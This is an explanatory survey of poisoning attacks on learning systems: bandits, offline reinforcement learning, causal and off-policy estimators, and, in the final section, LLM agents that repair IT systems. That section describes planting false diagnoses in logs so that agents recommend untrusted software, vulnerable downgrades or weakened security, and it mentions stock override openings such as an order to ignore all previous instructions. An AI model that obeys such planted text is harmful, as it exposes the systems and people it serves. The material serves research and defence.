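*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) considers an attacker who can't falsify rewards but can change which action is carried out. The agent chooses one action, the attacker substitutes another, and the agent credits the resulting reward to the action it chose. Over T rounds, about log T substitutions are enough to make the UCB algorithm favor any target action except the worst one. If the target is the worst action, the attacker has nothing worse to substitute for the others.

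### Cheaper attacks, and learners that expect an adversary

UCB can fall to even less effort. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, starts from what it costs to suppress an action the agent has tried c times. The attacker must lower its average by the gap plus the uncertainty bonus, and must do so across c records, which costs about

c(Δ + 3σ√(log T / c)) = cΔ + 3σ√(c log T).

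This is smallest when c is 1, so the attacker should lie as early and as drastically as possible. If T is known in advance, one false report per action is enough. If it isn't, the attacker pushes an action's average further down each time the agent returns to it, which happens only about log log T times. The total change to the rewards is of order √log T, and Zuo proves that no successful attack on UCB can make do with less, apart from log log factors. Epsilon-greedy is harder to attack because it keeps trying actions at random whatever their averages, so the number of rewards the attacker has to falsify grows with log T.

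However, an attacker can report a drastic lie only if the reward can take extreme values. For a million rounds, Zuo's single report would have to be at least 11 standard deviations below the target's average. An attacker might manage that if the reward is a sum of money, but not with yes/no outcomes, where the worst possible report is a complaint.

Exp3 and other algorithms for "adversarial bandits" are an obvious alternative to UCB because they don't assume that each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution. They allow any sequence of rewards within set limits, and choose actions partly at random so that an opponent can't predict them. Their regret grows more slowly than T, usually like √T, even if an adversary picked the rewards.

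*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that a guarantee of low regret doesn't protect the agent. The attacker reports the worst possible outcome whenever the agent takes a non-target action, and otherwise tells the truth. The agent can't distinguish this from a world where the false reports are true and the target is the best action. Its low-regret guarantee ensures that it finds the target, so algorithms with lower regret are easier to mislead. If the target's true outcomes always stay some fixed distance from the worst possible value, an attack on Exp3 over T rounds requires a total change to the reported outcomes on the order of √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. Without that condition, the attacker must sometimes improve the target's reported outcomes too, and the total change rises to the order of T^(3/4), or about 32,000. That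 is still a small fraction of a million, and according to the paper, no attack that works without knowing the agent's algorithm can achieve a lower order.

### What a robust learner can guarantee

An agent can defend itself if the attacker can falsify only a limited number of outcomes. Suppose the refund agent knows that this limit is 265. It can then try each action a little over 2,650 times before it relies on the comparison. Over that many cases, 265 false complaints lower an average by less than 0.10, which isn't enough to reverse the true gap (leaving chance aside). This defense adds about 265 to the agent's regret (2,650 skipped checks at 0.10 each), roughly the number of outcomes the attacker can falsify.

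Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, turn this idea into an algorithm. They measure the attack by the total corruption C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker made to any action's reward in that round. If the agent knows a limit on C, it widens the margin of error around each average by C/n and rules out an action only when the wider margins do not overlap.

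Usually the agent doesn't know the total corruption C. One solution is to run about log T copies of the learning algorithm in parallel, using copy ℓ in a randomly chosen fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the rounds. The tenth copy handles about one round in 1,024, so if the attacker introduces 1,000 units of corruption, this copy meets about one unit on average. It learns slowly, but its conclusions are more reliable, so when it rules out an action, all the faster copies drop that action too. Regret then grows in proportion to C times the number of actions times the sum of 1/Δ over the worse actions, up to logarithmic factors.

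*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduces this to the order of KC plus the regret without an attack. Its algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs that grow roughly fourfold in length. In each epoch, it tries apparently poor actions only a few times, but it never drops them entirely. It also bases each epoch's choices only on the previous epoch, so falsified outcomes from early epochs soon lose their influence. Gupta and colleagues left open whether the factor K is necessary. Later work extended the approach to other kinds of bandit. For example, *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) covers agents that learn to rank items in a list.

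Gupta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order C, the total amount of corruption. In their example, one action's true reward is always 0 and the other's is always 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards on heads, which amounts to about C units of corruption. Each action then shows a reward of 1 half the time, at random, so the agent can only guess which is better. It guesses wrong in about C of those rounds and loses 1 each time. If an attacker falsifies a constant share of all T rounds, C grows in proportion to T, and so can the regret, which means that more data need not reduce the average regret per round.

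The attack results and these guarantees seem to conflict, but the two groups of papers give the attacker different powers and measure corruption differently. If they used the same model, an attack that needs only log T of corruption should make a robust agent lose only about log T, and so should fail. Jun and colleagues' attacker sees which action the agent took, and only the reports it changes count as corruption. In the robust-bandit model, the attacker has to prepare false rewards for every action before the agent makes its random choice, and C counts them whether or not the agent sees them.

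The refund attack shows how far apart the two measures can be. The attacker falsified only 265 reports but had to be ready to lie about checking in all million rounds, so C is about 600,000. The agent's regret cannot exceed 100,000, so a bound of order 600,000 is useless. An attacker who sees the action first can therefore still steer these robust algorithms by falsifying few reports. Jun and colleagues point out that the simple attack works on any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T, provided the attacker knows the true means.

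Knowing the attacker's budget helps even then, because altering 265 of 2,650 reports can't move their average by more than 0.10, no matter when the attacker chooses which ones to alter. Liu and Lai apply the same principle to attacks that substitute actions. If the agent knows that the attacker will make at most A substitutions, its regret is on the order of A or log T, whichever is larger.

### Lies that have to look plausible

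Drastically falsifying outcomes takes an attacker little effort, but it leaves traces. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a simple test for the agent. After every round, the agent computes a range for each action, which is the action's average reward so far plus or minus a margin of error. If the rewards are genuine and come from a fixed distribution, all of an action's ranges should contain its true mean. If no single value lies in all of them, the agent declares an attack. The designer can set the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%.

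Most earlier attacks fail this test when they have to move an average far from where it started. Wang and colleagues prove that, for UCB and epsilon-greedy, whether a stealthy attack can succeed depends on the first reward recorded for the action the agent tries first. If that reward exceeds the target's true mean by more than the margin for a single record, an attacker is very unlikely to succeed undetected with a total change to rewards that grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, the stealthy attack they construct can succeed. With two actions and a 5% false-alarm rate, their formula gives a margin of about 3.1σ.

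A yes/no outcome has a σ of up to 0.5 in this formula, which makes the margin about 1.6, but two such outcomes can't differ by more than 1. For the refund agent, then, the condition that rules out a stealthy attack can never hold. The test also looks only for inconsistency, so it misses an attacker who subtracts the same amount from every non-target reward, starting with the first, because the record is consistent even though its mean is wrong. This constant attack succeeds whenever the amount is larger than the largest gap, so the attacker needs only a rough idea of the true rewards. The test also assumes that genuine rewards don't drift over time, and in a shop with changing customers they probably would.

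### Poisoned logs of whole sequences

Many agents make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next situation. Offline, or batch, reinforcement learning trains such an agent on a log without letting it experiment. Each record holds a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. The agent estimates the average reward of each action in each situation and the probability of each situation that could follow. It then computes the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest total reward, usually multiplying future rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay.

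Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, prove that an attacker who can change every reward in such a log, and nothing else, can teach the agent any policy, provided every action appears at least once in every situation. With discount factor γ, the attacker picks a positive number m and sets the reward to (1 − γ)m when the logged action matches the attacker's policy and to −γm otherwise. An agent that always follows the policy expects a discounted total of (1 − γ)m + γm = m. If it deviates once and then returns to the policy, it expects −γm + γm = 0. The attacker's policy is therefore best in every situation.

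A real attacker would look for the smallest changes that work. Ma and colleagues show how to find them by solving a convex optimisation problem, which computers can do reliably. They measure the size of a set of changes by the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Simulated task | What the attack achieved | Size of the changes | Size of the original rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grid world | Sent the agent along a route the attacker chose | 2.64 | 21.61 |
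| Second grid world | Sent the agent to a more distant goal | 0.38 | 11.09 |
| Vehicle control | Drove the vehicle to a different destination | 0.73 | 112.94 |

The vehicle's log had 400 records, so the typical change was about 0.04 on rewards with a typical size of 5.6, too small to notice by eye. But the attacker knew the whole log and the learning algorithm, and the grid worlds had just one record for each action in each situation. The paper's lower bound on the total change grows with the number of records for the least-recorded combination of action and situation, so rare combinations again leave a log vulnerable, while poisoning a log with more repetition can require a larger total change.

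*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence with a certificate, which is a proven number of false records the agent can tolerate. The defence works on trajectories, which are complete logged runs.

1. Assign each trajectory to one of u groups by a fixed calculation on its contents, so that other records can't affect where it goes.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each situation, let the policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.

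Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one group, so it changes at most one policy's vote. If the leading action is ahead by more than 2k votes, k additions or removals cannot change the decision. With 50 policies and a vote of 35 to 15, the agent can tolerate nine such changes. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Wu and colleagues also pool votes from neighbouring time steps. This strengthened the certificates in the video game Freeway, where good actions change slowly, but often did not in the game Breakout or a highway-driving simulation. Another method computes a lower bound on the total reward by searching every course of action the attacker could cause, but it assumes an environment without randomness.

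The certificate guarantees that the agent makes the same decision it would have made with the clean log, but that decision may not be a good one. With 50 policies and simple voting, the guarantee also covers at most 24 changed runs, even if the log holds a million. Splitting the log into more groups would raise this limit, but each policy would then learn from less data. COPA is therefore better suited to logs in which false runs are hard to produce than to systems where anyone can generate thousands.

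### When the reward channel itself is false

All of these defences limit how much the attacker can change. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can learn without such a limit. In its model, every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may be any function of the state and the true reward. The model covers faulty sensors and agents that tamper with their own rewards, and applies equally to an outsider who falsifies an agent's rewards.

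"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, no agent can be relied on to do well. Any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to compensate. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other.

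Learning agents can fail badly even when few states have false rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which at most two states have false rewards, good states are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that pursues observed reward can still end up in a state with almost no true reward. So can one that reasons explicitly about corruption, because it has no evidence about which rewards are false. If the false rewards could be in any of 100 states, either agent's average loss per step can reach 0.99 out of a possible 1.

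The agent learns about each state only from that state, so nothing contradicts a false report. Everitt and colleagues address this with "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can also learn a state's reward from elsewhere, such as a human supervisor's evaluation. If at most q sources are corrupt, the agent can recover the true reward of any state that it can observe from one source known to be safe, or from more than 2q sources. With more than 2q sources, the uncorrupted ones all agree and outnumber the corrupt ones, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

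The refund shop has one source, complaints, but could add disputed card payments and a staff review of the same cases. If an attacker can corrupt only one of the three, the majority is right about every case that all three cover. This reasoning fails if the sources share a weakness, such as a database that one employee can edit, or if honest sources often disagree. A majority also gives no protection when the attacker can create new sources at will, because a thousand accounts run by one person may look like a thousand independent sources.

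## Experiments that poison causal estimates

Analysts who estimate an action's effect from a log usually weight the records by propensity, fit a regression, or do both, because a simple difference of averages doesn't correct for recorded confounders. Several research groups have measured how far an attacker can shift the resulting estimates.

### Why a rare case gets a large weight

Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) makes each record stand in for similar cases that went the other way. If an agent takes an action in one of every 50 cases of a certain kind, IPW counts each of those records 50 times. Write A = 1 for a record where the agent took the action and A = 0 where it did not, Y for the logged outcome, X for the features of the case and e(X) for the propensity. The estimate is the average over all records of

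AY/e(X) − (1 − A)Y/(1 − e(X)).

The part before the minus sign estimates the average outcome if every case had received the action, and the part after it estimates the average if none had.

In the refund log, the agent skipped the identity check for ten of 1,000 expensive purchases and 90 of 1,000 cheap ones. The propensity of skipping is 1% for expensive purchases and 9% for cheap ones, so each expensive skipped case has a weight of 100 and each cheap one a weight of about 11. Checked cases have weights close to 1.

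Augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW) adds a model that predicts outcomes. Let μ₁(X) be the predicted outcome for a case of kind X with the action, and μ₀(X) the prediction without it. Each record then gets a score,

φ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + [A/e(X)]·[Y − μ₁(X)] − [(1 − A)/(1 − e(X))]·[Y − μ₀(X)],

and the impact estimate is the average score. The difference μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) is the predicted effect for that kind of case. The remaining terms correct the predictions. If the agent took the action, the score adds the amount by which the outcome beat its prediction, multiplied by the propensity weight. If it did not, the score subtracts the corresponding amount for the other arm.

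Statisticians call AIPW doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct. When the outcome predictions are correct, their errors average to zero whatever the weights are. When the propensities are correct, the weighted errors make up for whatever the predictions got wrong. Both arguments assume genuine records drawn from the population, so neither applies when an attacker picks records whose prediction errors all point the same way.

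### What one record can do

The influence function measures the rate at which an estimate moves as copies of a single record replace a tiny share of the data. For a plain mean, a record's influence is its value minus the mean. For AIPW with both models held fixed, it is the record's score minus the current estimate. Adding the record to a log of n others then shifts the estimate by its influence divided by n + 1.

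In the refund log, the estimated impact of skipping the check is −0.10. A fraudster could plant one complaint-free case of an expensive purchase with no check. The predicted outcome for such a case is 0.60, so its score is −0.10 + 100 × (1 − 0.60) = 39.9 and its influence is 40. That single record among 2,001 moves the estimate to −0.08. A false complaint about a checked, cheap purchase has an influence of about 0.77, roughly one-fiftieth as large.

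If the agent's models stay fixed, six of the false successes would turn the estimate positive. The earlier calculation for the same log gave ten, because there the agent recalculated the averages after the attack. When the agent refits its models, the planted successes raise the predicted outcome for expensive unchecked purchases and make skipping the check look less rare among expensive purchases, so each one raises the estimate less. Most working systems do refit, so a calculation with fixed models underestimates how many false successes an attacker needs.

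### Choosing the worst plausible records

Kim turned this arithmetic into an audit that an analyst can run before trusting an estimate. It has four steps.

1. List the records that would pass ordinary checks. Kim calls this list the catalog. In the experiments, the features of each real case produced four candidates: with and without the action, each with an unusually good or an unusually bad outcome.
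2. Limit how many records can come from each source. The limits are nested, with versions of one case inside a contributor, contributors inside a site and sites inside a network.
3. Rank the candidates by their influence in the direction the attacker wants.
4. Go down the ranking and accept every record that doesn't break a limit.

Kim proves that, if the models stay fixed, choosing the most damaging available record at each step finds the worst possible set for every number of additions. This works because the records' influences add up and, with nested limits, giving up one accepted record never makes room for more than one other. Kim also checked the result against exhaustive searches of small catalogs. The analyst can read off the smallest number of added records that would reverse a decision, which shows how exposed an estimate is but not whether anyone has attacked it.

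To account for refitting, Kim derived a second influence score that includes a record's indirect effect through the two models. In 337 tests with a single added record, this score had a correlation of 0.999 with the actual change in the estimate, compared with 0.990 for the fixed-model score. The second score is less reliable for large attacks, so Kim used it to choose records and then reran the whole analysis to measure their effect.

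The main simulations used 1,500 records with eight features and a true effect of 0.5. The attacker added 15 records, or 1%, to push the estimate down. Each figure in the table is the median change in the estimate after refitting, over 60 simulated data sets.

| Added records | Good overlap | Moderate overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the attacker, both models correct | 0.113 | 0.413 | 1.761 |
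| Chosen by the attacker, outcome model wrong | 0.168 | 0.578 | 2.477 |
| Chosen by the attacker, propensity model wrong | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.736 |
| Plausible records at random, both models correct | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

With poor overlap, 15 records among 1,500 moved the estimate by more than three times the true effect, enough to make a helpful action look very harmful. The weights account for much of the difference between the columns. In the simulations' formula, a case that received the unlikely action and has a propensity score two standard deviations from the average gets a weight of about 5 with good overlap, 17 with moderate overlap and 105 with poor overlap.

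At least one model is correct in every row of the table, so AIPW's guarantee covers them all, but the attack worked in every row where the attacker chose the records. The estimate moved least when the propensity model was wrong. Kim doesn't explain this, but a propensity model that misses part of what drives the agent's choices will probably produce less extreme weights.

Random additions did not move the estimate, so tests with random errors are a poor guide to what an attacker could do. With moderate overlap and 0.5% additions, repeating the single worst record moved the estimate by 0.368, slightly more than the 0.352 from adding a spread of different records. At 5%, the different records moved it by 0.507 and the repeated record by only 0.247, because refitting absorbed the copies. A filter for duplicates would therefore remove the weaker version of a large attack. With the model held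 fixed, the calculated shift at 5% was 2.248, more than four times what the attacker achieved after refitting.

Kim also audited real data on 1,566 smokers. Those who quit gained an estimated 3.40 kg more over ten years than those who did not, with a standard error of 0.44 kg. Adding 16 records, 1% of the sample, moved the estimate down by 1.34 kg or up by 1.48 kg, more than three standard errors either way. With 5% added, the downward attack reduced the estimate to about 0.04 kg. On ten benchmark data sets, each with 4,802 records of real features and simulated outcomes, adding 1% more records moved the estimate by a median of 0.415.

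The catalog assumes that the attacker can decide which action each record describes, which matters a great deal for AI agents. A hospital or data vendor that submits finished records can do this, but a customer who asks for a refund can't. Fraudsters who planted expensive requests in the refund log would get the unchecked treatment only about once in a hundred tries.

### Capping weights and limiting sources

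The obvious fix is to cap the weights. With a cap of 20, the false success in the refund log has an influence of 8 instead of 40. But capped weights no longer fully correct the outcome model's mistakes, so the estimate can be biased even without an attack.

In Kim's simulations with poor overlap and 2% additions, the root-mean-square error was 1.37 without a cap on the weights, 0.39 with a cap of 10 and 0.22 with a cap of 3. On clean data, capping at 3 reduced the error slightly, from 0.070 to 0.062, but the outcome model was correct in that test, which is when capping does the least harm. For the smokers, a cap of 5 barely changed the original estimate and only modestly reduced the damage from 16 records, to 1.12 kg downward and 1.21 kg upward, because some of the vulnerability doesn't come from extreme weights.

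Limiting how many records each source could add gave little protection once the models were refitted. Kim simulated a network of eight sites with 20 contributors each and 1,600 records in all, and let the attacker add up to 5%, or 80 records. The strictest policy allowed one record per contributor, four per site and 32 in total. With fixed models, it cut the worst-case movement in the estimate by 60%, from 4.47 to 1.79. With refitted models, it cut the movement by only 8.8%, from 0.605 to 0.552, even though the attacker had lost more than half the planted records. According to Kim, the limits mainly restrict what planted records add to the estimate directly, and the attacker can still move it by distorting the refitted models. The limits did spread the attack across sites, reducing the busiest site's share of the planted records from 37% to 12.5%.

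Kim also proved an upper bound on how far an attacker can move a capped estimate after refitting, under conditions that keep the refitted models stable. If the bound is smaller than the movement needed to change a decision, no attack in the catalog can change it. The bound held in all 750 tests, but even in the most favourable setting the median ratio of bound to actual movement was about 10,900, so it would hardly ever show that a real decision is safe. The influence scores were much more useful for comparing caps, though they provide no guarantee.

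### Poisoned estimates of a whole policy

An agent that makes a series of decisions may want to know how a new policy would do before it tries it. Off-policy evaluation answers this from data recorded under a different policy. Importance sampling, one common approach, weights each logged run by how much more likely the new policy was to produce it:

weight = product over steps of (new policy's probability of the logged action ÷ old policy's probability of it).

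This method applies propensity weighting at every step and multiplies the weights. If the old policy took each action in a ten-step run half the time and the new policy would always take it, the run gets a weight of 2^10, or 1,024.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on five such estimators. It was first presented in 2022, before Kim's work on treatment effects. The attacker slightly alters the recorded situations but leaves the actions and rewards unchanged. Because the estimator infers the old policy's probabilities from the log, these changes can make ordinary actions look improbable and inflate their weights. The attacker uses influence functions to find which records most affect the estimate and in which direction to shift each one.

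The tests covered simulated cancer and HIV treatment and three control problems. According to the paper, corrupting 3% to 5% of the recorded situations produced errors above 340% in the HIV task and 100% in Mountain Car, where an agent has to drive a car up a hill. A fuller comparison gives these ranges for the percentage error:

| Task | BRM | PDIS | WDR | WIS | CPDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
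| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 9–11 | 3.4–3.7 | 0.7 | 0.5–0.6 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 1.4–2.4 | 140–893 | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Grid world | 95–98 | 97–98 | 26–27 | 0 | 0 |
| Cartpole | 0 | 4.5–41 billion | 0 | under 0.1 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | under 0.1 | 98–100 | under 0.1 | 100 | 47–99 |

Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) fits a function to predict long-run reward, without importance weights. The per-decision estimator (PDIS) weights each reward separately. The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) combines the two approaches, and an attacker can attack it through either. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) and its per-decision version (CPDIS) divide by the sum of the weights.

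The caption gives the corrupted share as 1.0, which in the paper's notation would mean every record, but the introduction gives a share of 3% to 5% for the same HIV figure. The pattern across estimators is therefore safer to rely on than the exact sizes.

WIS and CPDIS held up best, and Lobo and colleagues suggest this is because both estimators divide by the total weight. A weighted average can't leave the range of the values in the log, however large one weight becomes, which rules out errors in the billions. But it can still depend on a handful of runs, which may be why both estimators failed badly in Mountain Car. The two estimators that had done worst on HIV did fine there, and no estimator was safe on every task.

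Changing random records in random directions had almost no effect. In the cancer and HIV tasks, however, shifting random records in the right direction did nearly as much damage as the full attack, so the attacker gained little in those tasks from knowing which records to pick.

Later papers extend the idea from evaluating policies to training them. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the usual limit on changes to each record with one overall budget, which it allocates to the records to which the trained agent is most sensitive. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks coverage, the counterpart of overlap for sequences of decisions. Its attacker contributes to a shared data set, can access only part of it and needs no expertise in the task.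 *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses certified defenses against attackers who corrupt whole runs during collection and those who alter single steps afterwards.

### Removing true records

If trusted staff or sensors sign every record cryptographically, an attacker can't alter or invent records but may still be able to delete some. In the refund log with 1,000 cases in each arm, deleting 143 complaints from the skipped-check arm raises its share of good cases from 60% to 70%, and all the remaining records are genuine. The attacker would have to add 334 false successes to reach the same figure.

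In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) looked at how much published findings depend on a few observations. They wanted to know whether economic results would carry over to slightly different populations, and were not considering an attacker. Trying every subset is impractical because there are about a billion ways to drop four observations out of 400. Instead, they compute each observation's influence, drop the most influential ones and rerun the analysis once to confirm the change.

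Oregon allocated places in its Medicaid health insurance programme by lottery, and a study of more than 20,000 people found that winners reported better health, with most results highly statistically significant. For most of the seven health measures, dropping about half a percent of the sample reversed the sign of the estimated effect. For one measure, removing ten or eleven people made the result statistically insignificant. In a study of small loans in Mexico, one household out of about 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on profits was positive or negative.

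Other findings were much harder to overturn. In a study of Mexican cash transfers, reversing the estimated benefit to poor households in the last period required removing 697 households, 6.6% of the sample. But the estimated spillover to their better-off neighbours lost statistical significance after three households were removed. Trimming outliers had not prevented this, since the original researchers had already removed the highest spenders from that group.

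More data doesn't solve it either. If the influences follow a bell curve, dropping the worst 1% of n observations moves the estimate by about 0.027√n standard errors, which is 2.7 at 10,000 observations and 27 at a million. The estimate moves by the same amount however large the sample is, but the standard error shrinks, much as with planted records. An effect therefore survives if it is large compared with the ordinary variation between cases, but not if it is small and significant only because the sample is huge.

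The approximation can also miss a subset that a finding depends on. Rerunning the analysis without the data it selects proves the finding fragile if the sign flips, but does not prove it robust if the sign holds. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) studies when the approximation fails in ordinary data, with no adversary.

An attacker may hide individual values rather than whole records. In *Deception by Omission*, Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) used this method to make causal discovery software miss a real causal link. The attacker first chooses a false causal model for the analyst to infer. The attacker then leaves each combination of values visible with a probability proportional to its frequency under the false model divided by its true frequency. The visible data look like a fair sample from the false model, although every visible value is true.

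In a simulation with three variables, the attacker hid 27% of all values, and every algorithm tested lost the targeted link in every trial. Hiding the same amount at random never removed the link. In a real biological data set with 853 samples, the attacker hid about 14% of the values, and most of the algorithms lost the link in 70% to 100% of trials, compared with 15% to 65% when values were hidden at random. One algorithm lost the link in every trial under both conditions, so its result can't be used to judge the attack.

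*Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to ordinary regressions. The attacker picks a feature that clearly predicts the outcome, such as local income for California house prices, and hides enough of its values to make it look irrelevant. On four public data sets, this usually required hiding between 4.5% and 18% of the feature's values, though one attack on the housing data hid 40%. The attack succeeded whenever the attacker knew how the analyst handled missing values, whereas hiding the same number of values at random never worked. The attack barely reduces predictive accuracy. In a two-feature illustration, hiding 8.4% of one feature's values cut accuracy only from 83.6% to 83.1%, so an agent that monitors its accuracy would see nothing odd.

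They also tried two defences designed for planted records, which score each record against clean data and discard the worst. One worked on the housing data after discarding 30% of the records, but the other failed on wine-quality data even after discarding half.

### Rigging who gets the action

Randomised trials avoid confounding only if the assignment is actually random. Researchers often check this by comparing the two groups' recorded features, and some procedures choose an assignment that balances them. Babaei, Alemohammad and Baraniuk (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Methods for Randomized Controlled Trials Are Not Adversarially Robust*, searched for assignments that pass such checks but still give a wrong estimate.

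The search needs to know each participant's outcome both with and without treatment, so it used a partly simulated benchmark that supplies both. It found well-balanced groups whose estimated effect was off by more than six standard deviations of the error that random assignment would cause. One such assignment gave an estimate further from the truth than any of a million random assignments did. This can happen because the groups are balanced only on recorded features, and people who match on those can still differ in how well they will do. Larger trials didn't help, because the worst-case error stays about the same while the error from random assignment shrinks.

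No real attacker knows both outcomes. When Babaei and colleagues estimated the missing ones with a machine-learning model, the average error fell to about 1.5 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the worst case. If the errors follow a bell curve, genuine randomisation produces a deviation at least that large about 13% of the time. Even this attacker needs outcomes from an earlier trial and control over the next assignment. An agent that draws its own random numbers and never redraws them to improve the balance between the groups makes this attack difficult.

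### How much the attacker has to know

Nearly all these experiments assume the attacker can see the whole pipeline. Kim's attacker knows the fitted models. Lobo and colleagues give the attacker the full log, the policy under evaluation and the estimation method, arguing that medical models are often public so that others can vet them. The results show what is possible but not how often a real outsider would succeed. Kim's random additions are a poor guide to that too, since a fraudster wouldn't be trying to plant records at random.

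There is some evidence that an attack designed for one method of analysis can work against others. Koyuncu and colleagues designed their causal-discovery attack against one family of algorithms, but in their three-variable simulation it also worked against quite different ones. In their regression experiments, attacks meant for analysts who discard incomplete records usually worked against analysts who filled in the missing values, but attacks meant for analysts who fill in the average often failed against analysts who used other methods.

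The AIPW formula also shows roughly how much partial knowledge helps an attacker. An outsider can usually guess whether a record will raise or lower the estimate, because that depends mostly on whether its outcome is better or worse than expected for that action. The size of the change depends on the propensity, which the outsider may not know. In the refund log with 100 skipped checks, fraudsters who can choose the arm need ten false successes if they target expensive purchases, but about 34 if they copy the usual mix of skipped cases.

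## Experiments on agents that act on system logs

Other researchers have tested attacks by outsiders who know almost nothing about the target system. These attacks target agents that maintain computer systems and read logs to work out what went wrong and how to fix it.

### From an alert to a remedy

Many companies now use LLM agents to diagnose and repair faults in their websites and servers, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's work into three stages.

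1. An alert, a complaint from a user or a regular schedule starts the agent.
2. The agent reads logs, metrics and request traces, and may run commands to inspect the system.
3. It names a cause and a remedy. An engineer or another agent then applies the remedy.

Pasquini and colleagues show part of one run. The alert reported many 404 ("page not found") errors. The agent listed the parts of the system, read the web server's logs and traces, and checked the firewall rules. It concluded that a configuration mistake was keeping a recommendation service from connecting to a port, and proposed correcting the port settings.

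*SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents that have more freedom. It puts an agent in continuous charge of a live application while faults occur and overlap. Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins, and it decides when and how to intervene.

When an agent chooses a remedy, it estimates the remedy's impact by predicting that the errors will stop if it applies the fix. It often bases this prediction on what it reads about the fault, without comparing any averages. An attacker who can write to the telemetry can therefore insert a conclusion for the agent to adopt.

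Outsiders can write to a system log by causing errors. The system may record the username someone typed in a failed login or the address someone requested when a page is missing.

### A false explanation with a harmful remedy

Pasquini and colleagues planted entries that paired a plausible cause for the errors with a matching remedy. The remedies were to install software from an untrusted source, return a service to a version with known security flaws, or weaken a security setting. An automated tool sent malformed requests to every part of the application it could reach. These requests carried the planted text into the telemetry and produced enough errors to set off an alert.

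The researchers tested two agent frameworks (ReAct and Flash), two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three demonstration applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site). They combined these with the three remedies and ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. The applications themselves had no faults. The attacker's requests caused the errors, so the correct diagnosis was that someone was sending bad requests.

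An attack counted as successful if the agent's final remedy matched the planted one. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 or so trials they checked by hand. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials overall, 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. The Flash agent with GPT-4.1 chose the planted remedy in 82.2% of its trials. When that agent inspected the system on a schedule, without an alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

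The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and cited it as the reason for the errors. An engineer reviewing that report would have found a specific, accurate fact used to support a harmful change.

None of the ordinary prompt injections worked in the same setting. The researchers took ten standard openings, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and attached a harmful remedy to each. They ran each injection three times on the combination of agent, model and application that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs, ignored it in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in the rest.

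This comparison isolates the effect of the wording, since the delivery method was the same. It doesn't cleanly separate instructions from evidence, because the successful entries also contained instructions. Those instructions served as advice that fitted the agent's existing task, whereas the standard injections were meant to replace that task.

Most of the failed attacks were on the hotel site, where outsiders could write only to traces that recorded requested web addresses. URL encoding garbled the planted text, and agents often ignored it. On the shop site, the agent sometimes never read a planted entry because there was so much other telemetry that outsiders couldn't alter. In other runs, the agent recognised the attack. The paper's breakdown covers 20 failed runs, although a 90% success rate implies 18.

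### Removing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also tested three programs that detect prompt injections. Two, from Microsoft and Meta, missed every planted entry, and the third caught 15%. The researchers therefore built a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text from the telemetry before the agent reads it, without trying to judge whether the text is malicious.

1. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a unique harmless marker through every input the application accepts.
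2. The defender searches the telemetry for the marker, which shows which fields outsiders can write to.
3. A language model writes a template for each kind of record that contains such a field.
4. Once the agent is running, the software replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12".

The same text always receives the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Engineers can still read the original records.

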